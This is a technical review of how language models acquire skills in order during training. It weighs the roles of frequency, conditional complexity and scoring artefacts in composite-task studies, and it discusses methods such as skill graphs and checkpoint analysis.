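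Another experiment bears on the all-or-nothing approximation. Each of 32 tasks combined one private bit with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks. In one task that was examined closely, the network learned the private bit at step 750 and the shared parity at step 12,550. Between those steps, the loss stayed near half a bit, as expected for a network that has learned only the private bit. That bit determines the answer half the time, and otherwise both answers are equally likely.

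No single acquisition time therefore describes the task's learning well, although the network learned each of its two parts fairly abruptly. The step numbers are also only approximate guides to the timing. The network first answered every test example of the task correctly at step 11,400, before the shared parity counted as acquired. The two events used different measures, which may explain the apparent inversion.

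### Where the approximations fail

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but Minniti and colleagues trained the network on the 64 parities with Adam. The difference matters because Adam rescales the gradient. In Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, a toy problem shows why. Suppose each word $k$ has its own weight $w_k$, which should go to zero, and a frequency $\pi_k$. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives

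$$w_k^{(t)} = (1-\pi_k)^t\, w_k^{(0)}.$$

The weight falls to 1% of its starting value in about 44 steps for a word with a frequency of 0.1 and about 4,600 steps for one with a frequency of 0.001. Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed, so frequency doesn't affect their early progress.

Kunstner and colleagues saw a similar contrast in GPT-2 small. They sorted the target words by frequency and split them into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on every group.

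This is consistent with Liu, Liu and colleagues' result that, under sign descent, a rare skill is learned only after a common one. Skills in a real network can compete because they share weights, while each word in the toy problem has its own weight.

Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how many steps gradient descent and sign descent need to train a simple model that predicts each word from the one before. They assumed that the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, which is roughly true of text. To reach a low error, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, while the number for sign descent grows with the square root of vocabulary size. Larger vocabularies contain rarer words, so rarity still slows learning under sign descent, but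 much less than under gradient descent.

Complexity matters more when frequency has a weaker effect. In the invented example, suppose learning time were proportional to $\kappa_q/p_q^{0.81}$, using the exponent that Michaud and colleagues measured with Adam. For the composite to be learned first, it would then have to be about nine times as common as the component, instead of six.

The assumption of little interference seems to hold better in large models. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained language models on ordinary text mixed with an invented task. They assigned hidden values to 100 random tokens, and the models had to judge whether the first of two tokens had the lower value. During training, the researchers compared the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task, using only the neurons most involved in the task.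 A similarity of zero means that the text pushes these neurons neither towards the task nor away from it.

In a model with 20 million weights, the similarity averaged 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch. In a model with 1 billion weights, it averaged less than 0.0001 and varied much less. The approximation is therefore poor for the smaller model and quite good for the larger one, at least for a task this unlike ordinary text. Skills that occur naturally in text have more in common with the rest of the data, so they may interfere with or help each other more.

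Huang and colleagues also kept the overall frequency of the task fixed and changed only the spacing of its examples. Models had a higher loss on the task when the examples came in widely separated bursts, an effect that overall frequency doesn't capture. Experiments with simpler networks suggest that this happens because common tasks overwrite what a small network learned from one burst before the next arrives.

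### Number names and natural language

Minniti and colleagues also looked for the rule in a task where they hadn't chosen the skills. They trained a small three-layer transformer on only 300 numbers of up to six digits to write numerals as English words, such as 346 as "three hundred forty six". By grouping predictions that improved at the same times, they recovered 13 candidate units. Three made nearly all their progress in the first interval between saved checkpoints. The others followed in separate waves between roughly steps 250 and 1,500.

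In a finer breakdown of the same run, into 22 units rather than 13, units learned later were rarer. The researchers could not measure conditional complexity directly, so they used a rough proxy, the number of parts of the network over which a unit's weight updates were spread. Depending on how finely they divided the run, the rank correlation between this proxy and acquisition time was 0.68 to 0.87, with later units scoring higher, and the correlation between acquisition time and frequency divided by the proxy was −0.74 to −0.78.

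The signs agree with the rule, but the test is weak. Minniti and colleagues derived the units, their frequencies and their complexity scores from the same training run as the acquisition times. A skill that involves updates all over the network isn't necessarily hard to learn, and the score doesn't compare how hard a unit is with and without its prerequisites. They describe the result as a consistency check, not an independent measurement.

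The 13 units also explained only about half of the variation in how much each step helped each prediction (45% to 53%, depending on the layer). A breakdown of the same size that allowed predictions to use a unit partially, and updates to do harm, explained 75% to 79%. Treating each unit as either needed or not needed therefore misses a fair amount of the variation, even in a task with tidy rules.

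They have not tested the rule on natural language, and they say it is unclear how well the approach would describe skills that develop gradually. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) provides evidence for the role of frequency. It reports that language models learn frequent tokens earlier on average and rare ones much later, with a clear trend across the whole range of frequencies. However, rare tokens may also be harder to predict, which could explain some of the delay, and findings about tokens may not apply to skills.

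### Can the observed order refute the rule?

If we infer conditional complexity from the learning order, the rule can't fail, because setting $\kappa_q = p_q T_q$ fits any list of acquisition times and frequencies perfectly. A skill with a frequency of 0.02 that is learned at time 500 gets a complexity of 10, and if it were learned at time 5,000, it would get 100. The estimate that the child parities were two to five times as complex as their parents has this problem, since it comes from the same results that were supposed to support the rule.

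The estimate becomes useful when it is used to predict another acquisition time. If a skill has a complexity of 10, doubling its frequency from 0.02 to 0.04 should reduce its acquisition time from 500 to 250, provided the network starts with the same skills. An acquisition time of 450 would count against the rule. Nam and colleagues did something close to this for independent parities. They fitted a constant on one skill, then used it to predict the learning times of five skills.

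One could test the conditional part in a similar way, by training networks on the composite alone. The time a fresh network takes gives the direct complexity, and the time taken by a network that has already learned the component gives the conditional complexity. Both are measured independently of the learning order in mixed data. Together with the time the component takes alone, they predict the frequency at which the composite should overtake its component in the mix. If the composite overtakes at a very different frequency, the rule is wrong or one of its approximations has failed. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent would help tell whether Adam was responsible.

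Researchers can calculate the complexity of some artificial tasks before training. The leap measure, for example, depends only on the function to be learned. Abbe and colleagues' target has terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits among $d$ inputs, and the measure predicts that the number of steps needed to learn each term in turn grows as $d$, $d^3$, $d^3$ and $d^4$. The 14-bit term would need $d^{13}$ steps by itself, but only five of its bits are new once the network has learned the nine-bit term. Learning the 14-bit term first would have refuted the prediction, but their network learned the terms in the expected order.

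Huang and colleagues also used simple regression tasks built from features of known strength, which let them set difficulty in advance. They proved that the best network of limited width keeps the features with the highest product of frequency and strength, and they expect training to pick up features in roughly that order. When they made some tasks much more complex than others, frequency alone no longer predicted what the networks learned, but the product still did. The tasks shared no features, so this result supports combining frequency with a fixed complexity but doesn't test whether learning one skill lowers the complexity of another.

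The difficulty of skills can also determine whether they are learned in order at all. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) trained transformers on artificial languages with two levels of random grammar rules. They controlled how sparse the rules were and could calculate exactly how much uncertainty remained about each token. In dense grammars with $V$ symbols, the transformers learned to predict a token from its nearest relative in the grammar after a number of steps proportional to $V$, and to use the full context after a number proportional to $V^3$. In sparse grammars, they learned both at once, after a number of steps proportional to $\sqrt{V}$. Both kinds of grammar had the same two levels, so the hierarchy alone could not predict whether the transformers would learn them separately.

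Nobody can calculate a leap or a grammar's sparsity for a skill such as writing gerunds in capitals. For skills in web text, the practical test is to estimate a skill's complexity from one training run, change its frequency in the data, and check whether the model in the next run learns the skill when the rule predicts.

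## What the order of acquisition in public checkpoints shows

Liu and colleagues used their 91 tasks and the public checkpoints of several model families to test their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis. The hypothesis is that models acquire skills in a stable order that different models share, and that they learn components before the composites built from them. The results largely support both parts, but it is much less clear that the composites came later because the models had to learn the components first.

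### A shared order across model families

Liu and colleagues scored OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights, OLMo-3 with 7 billion, the LLM360 project's Amber and Crystal, both with 7 billion, and Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion. They refer to nine models in the text but list ten in their main table of correlations, which also includes a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. They took about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training, or from the whole 300-billion-token run for Pythia.

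The 53 simple tasks range from copying a string to judging syllogisms. The 38 composite tasks chain two or three operations. Eight of these involve forming a gerund or a plural, and 22 involve translating a word, as in answering "hello" with "b", the first letter of the French "bonjour". The other eight only manipulate letters, for example by putting a word in lower case and giving its last letter.

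At the 80% threshold, copying and simple questions about what a pronoun refers to came early in all the models. Changing the case of a letter came next, then gerunds and plurals, then translation, and finally many harder tasks. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, with a mean of 0.81.

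The agreement depends on using the same threshold for every model. When the researchers instead counted a skill as acquired once a model reached a fixed fraction of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5. This may be because a weak model can reach half of a very low best score early without being able to do the task.

Differences in training data had surprisingly little effect on the order of acquisition. Amber was trained mainly on ordinary text and Crystal on a mixture with much more code, yet their orders correlate at 0.87. The smallest OLMo-2 model's order is closer to that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model (0.92) than to that of the largest OLMo-2 model (0.72), so model size seems to matter at least as much as family.

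Some of this agreement probably comes from tasks that neither model learned. Liu and colleagues put all the tasks a model never learned into one group at the end of its order, so any task that neither model learned counts as agreement. If two models fail on the same 40 of the 91 tasks and learn the other 51 in unrelated orders, their expected rank correlation is still 0.81.

The real orders almost certainly agree better than that. The mean correlation rose to 0.86 when the threshold was lowered to 50%, which should leave fewer tasks unlearned. But failures on the same tasks may explain why two small models from different families agree more closely than a small and a large model from the same family.

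### Composites that came before their components

Liu and colleagues also checked 76 cases in which a composite could be compared with its components. In 54 of them, the composite came no earlier than either component. The other 22 were inversions, in which the composite passed the threshold before one component (19 cases) or both (three cases). With 38 composites and at least nine models, there could have been more than 300 cases, so the 76 must be a selection or a summary.

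If components were strictly necessary, there would be no inversions, but they make up 29% of the cases. Some may be real, because a model might have memorised the composite answers or found a way to produce them without the component. Others may be due to how the tasks test the components.

All three cases in which the composite came before both components involve giving the first letter. In Liu and colleagues' example of the simple task, the model sees "the cat went up the tree" and has to answer "t". The composites ask for the first letter of a single word, such as the French for "hello". A model could easily learn to do this for single words before whole phrases, and then the composite would not require the skill that the simple task measures.

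The capitalisation test has the opposite problem. It covers only single letters, such as "B" for "b", while writing a gerund in capitals requires capitalising a whole word. A model may pass the letter test long before it can turn "running" into "RUNNING", so the test can make the component skill appear to be learned earlier than it is.

Some components also tend to appear earlier by luck because their tests have fewer questions. The capitalisation test has only 26 items, whereas the composites that involve plurals have 165. If a model's true accuracy is 75% on both, its chance of scoring above the 80% threshold at a given checkpoint is about 34% on the short test but only about 6% on the long one. Acquisition time is the first checkpoint above the threshold, so a single lucky score can make a skill appear to be acquired early.

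Ties make the figure of 54 harder to interpret. A composite that passes the threshold at the same checkpoint as its components counts as respecting the order, because it came "no earlier". The researchers describe their checkpoints as roughly 20 billion tokens apart, but 20 checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens are 50 billion apart on average. If a composite crosses the threshold 10 billion tokens before its component, a checkpoint has a 50% chance of falling between them at the smaller spacing and a 20% chance at the larger. Otherwise, the inversion looks like a tie and counts in favour of the hypothesis.

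A composite that a model never learns can't produce an inversion. Twelve of the 38 composites end by reversing the letters of a word, as in "gninnur", and the models usually scored zero on such tasks throughout training. Any of these among the 76 cases would fit the predicted order but give no evidence about when a model learns to combine skills.

The most informative cases would be those where a composite skill appeared at least one checkpoint after both of its components. Even then, the composite could have come later because it is rare or complex, which would make composites late in every model.

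### How scoring alone makes composites late

There is a further reason to expect composites to come late, and it has nothing to do with learning how to combine skills. Suppose that a model forms the right gerund 85% of the time and capitalises correctly 85% of the time, and that it gets the gerund in capitals right whenever it gets both steps right. If errors in the two steps are independent, its accuracy on the composite is

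$$0.85 \times 0.85 \approx 0.72.$$

If a skill counts as acquired at 80% accuracy, the model has acquired both components but not the composite, even though it has nothing left to learn about combining them. It acquires the composite once its accuracy on each component reaches 89.4%, the square root of 0.8. With four components, its accuracy on each would have to reach 94.6%.

The errors at the two steps may be correlated. If the model fails at both steps on the same verbs, it will get 85% of the composites right, and the composite will pass the threshold at the same time as its components. If it never fails at both steps on the same verb, it will get only 70% right.

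In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this effect in a diffusion model that generates images. Each image showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small. They trained the model on four of the eight combinations, then had it generate the other four. They scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct.

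The model first learned the combinations in its training data, then those that differed from a trained one in a single property, and finally the small blue triangle, which differed from every trained combination in at least two. The score for the small blue triangle rose abruptly when Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for the three properties, but smoothly when they averaged them. The model mastered colour last, and until then the low colour score kept the product low, regardless of the scores for shape and size.

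They then worked out how much delay multiplication would cause in a very simple model of learning. A task has $n$ parts. At each training step, the network has a probability $p$ of learning any part it still lacks, independently of the others, and it never forgets. The probability that it has all $n$ parts after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n.$$

Solving for the number of steps at which this probability reaches a threshold $P^*$ gives

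$$t^* = \left\lceil \frac{\log\!\big(1-(P^*)^{1/n}\big)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole step. The table shows the results for a 1% chance of learning each part per step and a threshold of 80%.

| Number of parts | Steps to reach the threshold | Relative to one part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 224 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 290 | 1.8 |

A skill with two parts takes about 40% longer to learn than a skill with one, even though neither part helps the network learn the other and combining them takes no practice. Each doubling of the number of parts adds about 65 steps, so the delay grows slowly. If a model needed 60 billion tokens to learn a component, it would need about 84 billion to learn a composite of two such components. With checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart, the composite would appear one or two checkpoints after its components, as we would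 also expect if the components had to be learned first.

In this simple model, delaying a part would still delay the composite, but only through the arithmetic of scoring. The prerequisite explanation claims that having one part makes something else easier to learn, which doesn't happen in this model. The scoring explanation therefore competes with the claim that a composite becomes learnable only after its components, even though in both explanations the components help produce the answer.

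Scoring probably explains only part of the delay. A product of two accuracies can't exceed either of them, so multiplication alone would produce an inversion only through noise or mismatched tests. Multiplying the accuracies also assumes that a model that can do both steps can combine them, but Llama 3 often couldn't in Khandelwal and Pavlick's tests. Real models may therefore learn composites later than multiplication predicts.

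Frequency can also override the order that multiplication predicts. Okawa and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces that varied in gender, hair colour and smile. The model learned one combination of these traits that was missing from its training data before it had mastered the combinations it had seen. The researchers attribute this exception to the uneven numbers of men and women in the photographs.

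### Predicting learning curves from inside the model

Liu and colleagues also looked for signs of the learning order in the models' internal states. They represented each task by a function vector, which is meant to capture what the model computes when it does that task. To obtain one, they gave the model prompts with worked examples of the task followed by a new question. They kept the prompts that it answered correctly, recorded the internal state at one layer just before the answer, and averaged:

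$$v_\tau = \frac{1}{|D_\tau^+|}\sum_{x \in D_\tau^+} h(x).$$

Here $D_\tau^+$ is the set of prompts for task $\tau$ that the model answered correctly, and $h(x)$ is its internal state on prompt $x$. They did this for every model except the largest OLMo-2, for which they used the combined output of a few attention heads that strongly affected the answers.

If two tasks with similar vectors have similar learning curves, it should be possible to predict one task's curve from the others. The researchers left out one composite at a time and predicted its accuracy at each point in training as a weighted sum of the accuracies on the other tasks:

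$$\hat a_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t).$$

The weights $w_j$ depend only on how close the vectors are, so they stay the same throughout training. The researchers tested this on 26 composite tasks, after discarding tasks whose scores hardly changed. The average $R^2$ ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models, where 1 would be a perfect match in shape. For the task of translating a French word into English capitals, the $R^2$ was 0.99 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model.

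These predictions fill in a missing accuracy curve rather than forecast future accuracy. Predicting the composite task's accuracy at 100 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores at 100 billion tokens. It also requires a model that can already answer some of the composite task's questions, because the function vector comes only from correct answers.

When the researchers used only the simple tasks for prediction, the average error rose in every model, and across models it went from about 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that composites share a difficulty that their components don't have, which they call a composition bottleneck. $R^2$ fell only moderately in most models and rose in two.

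A prediction can have a high $R^2$ and a large average error because $R^2$ here is the squared correlation between two curves, which ignores their height. If a model's real accuracy goes from 0% to 20% to 40% and the prediction goes from 20% to 60% to 100%, $R^2$ is a perfect 1, but the prediction is off by 40 percentage points on average. The predictions from the simple tasks therefore matched the shape of the composites' curves fairly well but often got the height wrong.

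A bottleneck in learning to combine skills would produce this pattern. Multiplying scores could too, because it puts the composite below both components. The prediction method may also contribute, since it gives values close to zero for a task whose vector is far from all the others. Leaving out the composites also removes the best predictors. For example, the curve for translating Spanish into English capitals is an obvious one to use to predict the curve for translating French into English capitals, whatever either task depends on.

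Likewise, the accurate predictions with all tasks included show that tasks a model represents in similar ways tend to improve together, not that one was needed for the other. It would help to compare them with predictions from the plain average of all the other curves, since most learning curves rise over training and even that average would correlate with many of them.

### School mathematics as a list of prerequisites

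A school curriculum reflects many judgements about which skills a pupil must learn before others. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024), in *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, checked whether language models learn mathematics in the same order. They took 44 skills, from kindergarten to eighth grade, from the Common Core, the curriculum that most US states use. For each skill, a program generated new problems in symbols and GPT-4 put them into words. GPT-4 then translated each problem back into symbols without seeing the original, and the researchers dropped any problem whose answer had changed.

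Mishra and colleagues scored checkpoints of Amber, Pythia and OLMo-2 on problems that test skills from different school grades. On average, the models did better on skills from earlier grades and improved on them sooner, although their training data followed no curriculum. The researchers suggest that skills may build on one another in the human reasoning that the models learn from.

The models didn't learn every skill in the order schools teach it. Pupils meet whole-number exponents in sixth grade, but the models learned them very quickly, probably because there are few small powers and a model can memorise them. The models learned early to add and subtract decimals but learned to do the same with fractions late, if at all, although both skills belong to the seventh-grade standards. They also did worse on second-grade word problems than on sums of up to four two-digit numbers. The word problems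 involved easier arithmetic, so the wording seems to have been harder for the models than the arithmetic.

The exceptions suggest that grade level is a proxy for several things. Sums with small numbers are probably more common on the web than systems of equations, and they take fewer steps. Adding 0.28 and 0.45 looks much like adding 28 and 45, but adding 7/3 and 2/5 takes three multiplications to get 35/15 and 6/15, and then an addition. An error at any step makes the answer wrong. The researchers also point out that models may split fractions into tokens less conveniently than decimals.

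They also found that all the skills improved smoothly, with no sudden jumps, so when a skill counts as acquired depends heavily on the threshold. If one skill rises slowly from the start and another rises late but fast, the first skill may be the first to reach 40% while the second is the first to reach 80%, and neither would clearly come before the other.

### Stronger tests with the same checkpoints

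Public checkpoints allow better tests than comparing two acquisition times. A first step could be to match composites and components on frequency. For Pythia and the OLMo models, researchers could count how often each verb's gerund occurs in the training text in lower case and in capitals. A word like "WARNING" may well be more common in capitals than many gerunds are in lower case. If models learn capitalised gerunds later only because they are rarer, a model should learn a capitalised gerund about as early as equally common lower-case ones. If it still learns the capitalised form later, something besides rarity must contribute to the delay.

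This wouldn't rule out complexity as an explanation, since the capitalised form still takes an extra operation. The model may also have memorised the most common forms as whole words, so the researchers would need some verbs that are only moderately common in capitals.

The order of acquisition can also be compared with the order that scoring alone would produce. This means multiplying the model's accuracies on the components at each checkpoint and comparing the product with its accuracy on the composite. In the invented table near the start of this report, the model forms 84% of gerunds correctly at 80 billion tokens and 93% at 100 billion. If it capitalised 95% of words correctly at both points, multiplication would give 80% and 88% for the composite, but the table has 3% and 12%. Scoring could not explain a gap that large, so the model would clearly have had more to learn after acquiring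 both components.

For the comparison to be fair, the component tests must match the steps in the composite task. The capitalisation test should use whole words, preferably the same gerunds as the composite task. The researchers should also check, verb by verb, how often the model gets both steps right, instead of assuming that the errors are independent.

A third approach uses the variation between training runs of the same model with different random seeds. If learning to form the gerund helps a model learn to write it in capitals, runs that learn the gerund unusually late should also learn the composite skill late. However, some runs may be slow at everything. Researchers therefore have to subtract each run's general speed, for instance its average acquisition time on unrelated skills, and check whether the remaining delays are still correlated. The average has to cover many skills, because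 any error in it shifts both delays by the same amount and makes them look related.

The runs for such a test already exist. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five Pythia model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten runs per size with the originals. Each run has a different seed, which changes both the starting weights and the order of the training data.

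Van der Wal and colleagues divided each training run into stages according to statistics of the weights. In the models with 160 million weights, every run first changed stage at step 2,000. They warn that the early stages may occur too consistently across seeds for researchers to match them with the development of particular mechanisms, and suggest that experiments that intervene in training may be necessary.

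The number of runs is also small. Liu and colleagues left out Pythia models below 410 million weights because they performed too poorly, so only the ten runs at the largest size are likely to be useful. Two of those had sudden spikes in loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. With the other eight, after correcting for speed, the correlation between the two delays would have to be at least about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

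Training runs may differ more on single questions than in overall accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues found that runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers. For most of training, two seeds of the same model agreed at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One run may therefore learn the gerund of "swim" early and another late, even if both learn gerunds in general at the same time. Researchers could check whether the run that learns "swimming" later also learns "SWIMMING" later.

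Even a strong correlation could have another explanation. The seed changes the order of the data, and if a run happens to include many texts about swimming early on, the model may learn both forms early without one helping the other. The packed training data for each seed is public, so researchers could check this by counting how often each form had occurred by each checkpoint.

### Splitting the loss by example and by direction

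The tests so far all require someone to choose the skills in advance. Kangaslahti and colleagues, whose three-digit addition model appeared earlier, developed a method that lets groups of examples emerge from the training run itself. They call it POLCA. It divides the change in an example's loss between two checkpoints among different directions in which the weights moved. To a first approximation, the share that belongs to a direction $b$ is

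$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle.$$

The first factor is how steeply the loss on example $x$ changes along $b$, and the second is how far the weights moved in that direction. The researchers choose directions in which the loss curves most sharply and add a correction for that curvature. They group examples whose loss falls at similar times along the same direction.

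In the addition model, grouping examples by their ordinary loss never produced a group in which more than 51% involved carrying a digit. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, POLCA separated noun phrases that rename the noun before them from similar phrases in lists. Along one direction, the loss on one group rose as the loss on the other fell.

The method could show whether the loss on a composite such as "RUNNING" falls at the same time and along the same direction as the loss on "running". If it does, the model is probably improving something that both predictions use. If the loss on "RUNNING" later falls again along a different direction, that would suggest the model is separately learning to combine the gerund with capitals. Plain accuracy would miss the first step, because "running" is still a wrong answer when the correct one is "RUNNING".

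Public checkpoints may be too far apart for this method. Kangaslahti and colleagues measured the addition model every 20 steps, while most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The formula assumes that the weights move only a little between measurements, which may not hold over 1,000 steps. Their models were also small, with 9 million and 40 million weights, and finding the directions takes a lot of compute in larger models. For now, the method is more useful to someone training a small model than to someone analysing a public one.

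### The same tasks after practice in formal logic

A more direct way to study the order is to change what a model has learned before its training on text begins. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, first trained a model with 254 million weights on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal derivations. The model received premises, a goal and the steps so far, all in logical symbols, and had to write the next step. They then replaced the parts that handle individual tokens, kept the rest of the network, and trained the resulting model on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary educational text.

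They compared this model with one that saw only the text and with two that first practised on different symbols. One learned to match brackets, and the other learned to sort lists and combine sets. They tracked the models' progress on 17 of the tasks from Liu and colleagues.

| Training before the text | Final average accuracy on the 17 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 77.3% |
| Sorting and sets | 76.8% |
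| Brackets | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 87.4% |

Cheng and colleagues report that the logic-trained model reached an average of 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the text-only model, a reduction far larger than the 2.5 billion tokens of logic it trained on. But the text-only model finished at 77.3%, so it either fell back after reaching 80% or never reached it, and the 36 billion figure is only rough. The choice of tasks also favours early practice on symbols, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with such practice reached 80%.

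All the models read the same kind of text, so differences in how often the text requires each skill can't explain the gap. What a model has already learned must affect when it acquires these skills, as the rule combining frequency and conditional complexity implies. Practice on symbols alone wasn't enough, since sorting and sets brought no gain. The logic-trained model was only slightly better at predicting text in general. Its loss on new text was about 0.01 nats lower than the text-only model's and the same as the bracket-trained model's.

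The broad order stayed the same. All four models improved rapidly on a grammar test and levelled off at about 80% after 10 to 25 billion tokens, but they kept improving at the 17 tasks throughout the run. Training on logic helped with some of the 17 tasks more than others. The gains were clearest in gerunds and plurals, reading comprehension and composites, where the logic-trained model beat the next best by 5.5 to 6.7 percentage points. We can't tell from these averages whether any two tasks changed places, or whether the composites improved because their components did.

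The experiment doesn't show that logic is a component of these skills. Writing a plural, for example, doesn't involve deriving a conclusion from premises. The network may instead have learned something more general from the derivations, such as tracking a symbol and copying it from far back in the text, which would help with many tasks. Logic would then be a prerequisite only in the weaker sense that it reduces the training needed, since the text-only model also learned much of what the tasks required.

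## Estimating a skill graph by training on selected data

Cheng and colleagues changed what one model had learned before it read any text. In *Skill-it!*, Chen and colleagues do something similar for a whole set of skills. They briefly train copies of a model on the data for different skills and record which other skills improve in a skill graph. Their sampling method, Skill-It, then uses the graph to choose the training data.

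### Drawing the arrows

The more thorough of their two procedures starts every run from the same model and trains it for $H$ steps. They train once on each skill alone and once on an equal mix of each pair. If the loss on skill B falls further with the mix of A and B than with B alone, they draw an arrow from A to B. The arrow's strength is the difference between the two falls. With $k$ skills, this takes $k$ single runs and $k(k-1)/2$ paired runs, so the total number of training steps grows as $Hk^2$. For 23 skills, this means 276 runs.

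The faster procedure does one training run for each of the $k$ skills, with a smaller number of steps $h$ per run, so its compute grows as $hk$. After training on skill A alone, it checks the loss on every other skill and draws an arrow from A to each one whose loss has fallen. It is also the only option when the target skill has test data but no training data.

The quicker procedure draws arrows much more readily. Suppose the loss on B starts at 3.0 and falls to 2.0 after training on B, to 2.2 after training on the mix, and to 2.9 after training on A. The thorough procedure draws no arrow from A to B, because the mix did worse than B alone, but the quicker one draws it because training on A lowered the loss on B at all. Chen and colleagues used the quicker procedure for all their graphs of natural text.

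Both procedures can miss the strictest prerequisites. Michaud and colleagues' networks learned a 16-bit parity only when the training data also included its four components. Training on one component alone would leave the loss on the composite at chance. Training on the composite and one component together would almost certainly do the same, because 12 of the 16 positions would still be unknown. Neither procedure would draw an arrow to the composite, although this is one of the clearest known cases of components making a composite learnable.

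*AutoMixer* (2025) describes a related "chicken-and-egg" dilemma. It is hard to tell which data help a model learn a skill until the model has begun to show that skill. To address this, the paper proposes measuring the influence of training examples at several checkpoints instead of one.

### From a graph to a training mixture

To turn the arrows into a training mixture, Chen and colleagues need a rule for how the data affect the loss. They divide training into rounds and assume that

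$$L_j^{t+1} = L_j^t\Big(1 - \alpha\sum_i A_{ij}\,p_i^t\Big).$$

Here $L_j^t$ is the loss on skill $j$ at the start of round $t$, $p_i^t$ is the share of that round's examples from skill $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow from $i$ to $j$. $A_{jj}$ is the effect of skill $j$'s own data, and $\alpha$ is a constant.

Under this rule, giving skill $i$ a larger share lowers the total loss in proportion to $\sum_j A_{ij}L_j^t$. Following that alone would put every example on the highest-scoring skill, so they add a penalty for moving far from the previous mixture. The result is the update

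$$p_i^{t+1} \propto p_i^t \exp\Big(\eta\sum_j A_{ij}L_j^t\Big),$$

where $\eta$ now sets how fast the mixture changes. In practice they sum over only the last few rounds, because otherwise each new update matters less and less.

In an invented example, capitalising and forming a gerund each have an arrow of strength 0.5 to writing a gerund in capitals, and every skill has a strength of 1 for its own data. Training starts with equal shares of data for each skill, and $\eta$ is 0.5.

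| Skill | Current loss | Score | Multiplier | New share | New share without arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalising | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 1.2 | 1.82 | 24% | 20% |
| Gerund | 1.2 | 1.2 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.2 | 3.00 | 40% | 32% |
| Gerund in capitals | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.72 | 36% | 48% |

The gerund gets the largest share of examples because the model still has a lot to learn about it and training on it also helps with the composite. Without the arrows, nearly half the examples would go to the composite.

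The arrows don't weaken once the model has learned a component. Suppose the loss is later 0.1 on each component and 1.5 on the composite. If we count only that round, capitalising and the gerund still get about 30% each, although the model has little left to learn from either.

The rule also cannot represent strict prerequisites. Since $A_{jj}$ is positive, examples of the composite lower its loss from the first round, whatever the model has learned so far. And because the rule is linear, the best way to learn a single target is always to train only on the kind of data that has the strongest effect on it. In the example, that would be the composite's own data. But Chen and colleagues' main finding is that training on a mix can work better than training on the target's own data. The rule could represent this only if the strength of its arrows depended on the mixture or on what the model had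 already learned.

### Dense and empty graphs

The density of a graph is the share of possible arrows it contains. Chen and colleagues built graphs for several datasets, using labels that seemed natural for each.

The researchers treated each type of instruction in Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses, as a skill, such as "list", "edit" or "calculate". The graph had 97.4% of the possible arrows, meaning that training on almost any type of instruction lowered the loss on almost every other, perhaps because they all teach the same format. Training on equal numbers of each type lowered the loss by only 0.007 on average compared with random sampling.

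In the Pile of Law, a collection of legal and administrative texts, they treated each source as a skill and found only 3.9% of the possible arrows. They took this to mean that the sources are independent. But an arrow is also missing when training on one source makes the model worse at another, so a nearly empty graph could mean that the sources interfere with one another.

Natural Instructions, with its task categories as skills, fell in between at 42.7%. The researchers expect a graph to be most useful in this middle range, because it distinguishes data that help with a skill from data that don't.

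The density therefore depends heavily on how the data is divided. A label that makes sense to people may not match something the model learns separately. The density also depends on the threshold. Since any fall in loss counts, a dense graph may consist largely of weak effects.

### What the selected data gained

The simplest experiments use the graph only to choose which skills to train on, and then sample those skills equally. In the LEGO task, each skill is finding the value at one link in a chain of reasoning. A model trained equally on the first three links reached a loss of 0.01 on the third link in 35.9% fewer steps than a model trained on the third link alone. Since only a third of its examples were about the third link, it needed about a fifth as many third-link examples.

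To teach a model to generate questions in Spanish, Chen and colleagues trained it on equal parts of that task, English question generation, Spanish question answering, and English question answering. The model's loss on Spanish question generation ended 4.1% lower than after training on that task alone, even though the mixture included only a quarter as many examples of it.

Adjusting the mixture during training with Skill-It raised the saving on the third LEGO link only from 35.9% to 38.1%, and the improvement on Spanish question generation only from 4.1% to 5.3%. Most of the benefit came from choosing which skills to include.

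The gains were much larger when the aim was to learn all five LEGO links in 6,000 steps.

| How they chose the examples | Average accuracy on the five links | Accuracy on the fifth link |
|---|---|---|
| At random from unbalanced data | 62.9% | 54.4% |
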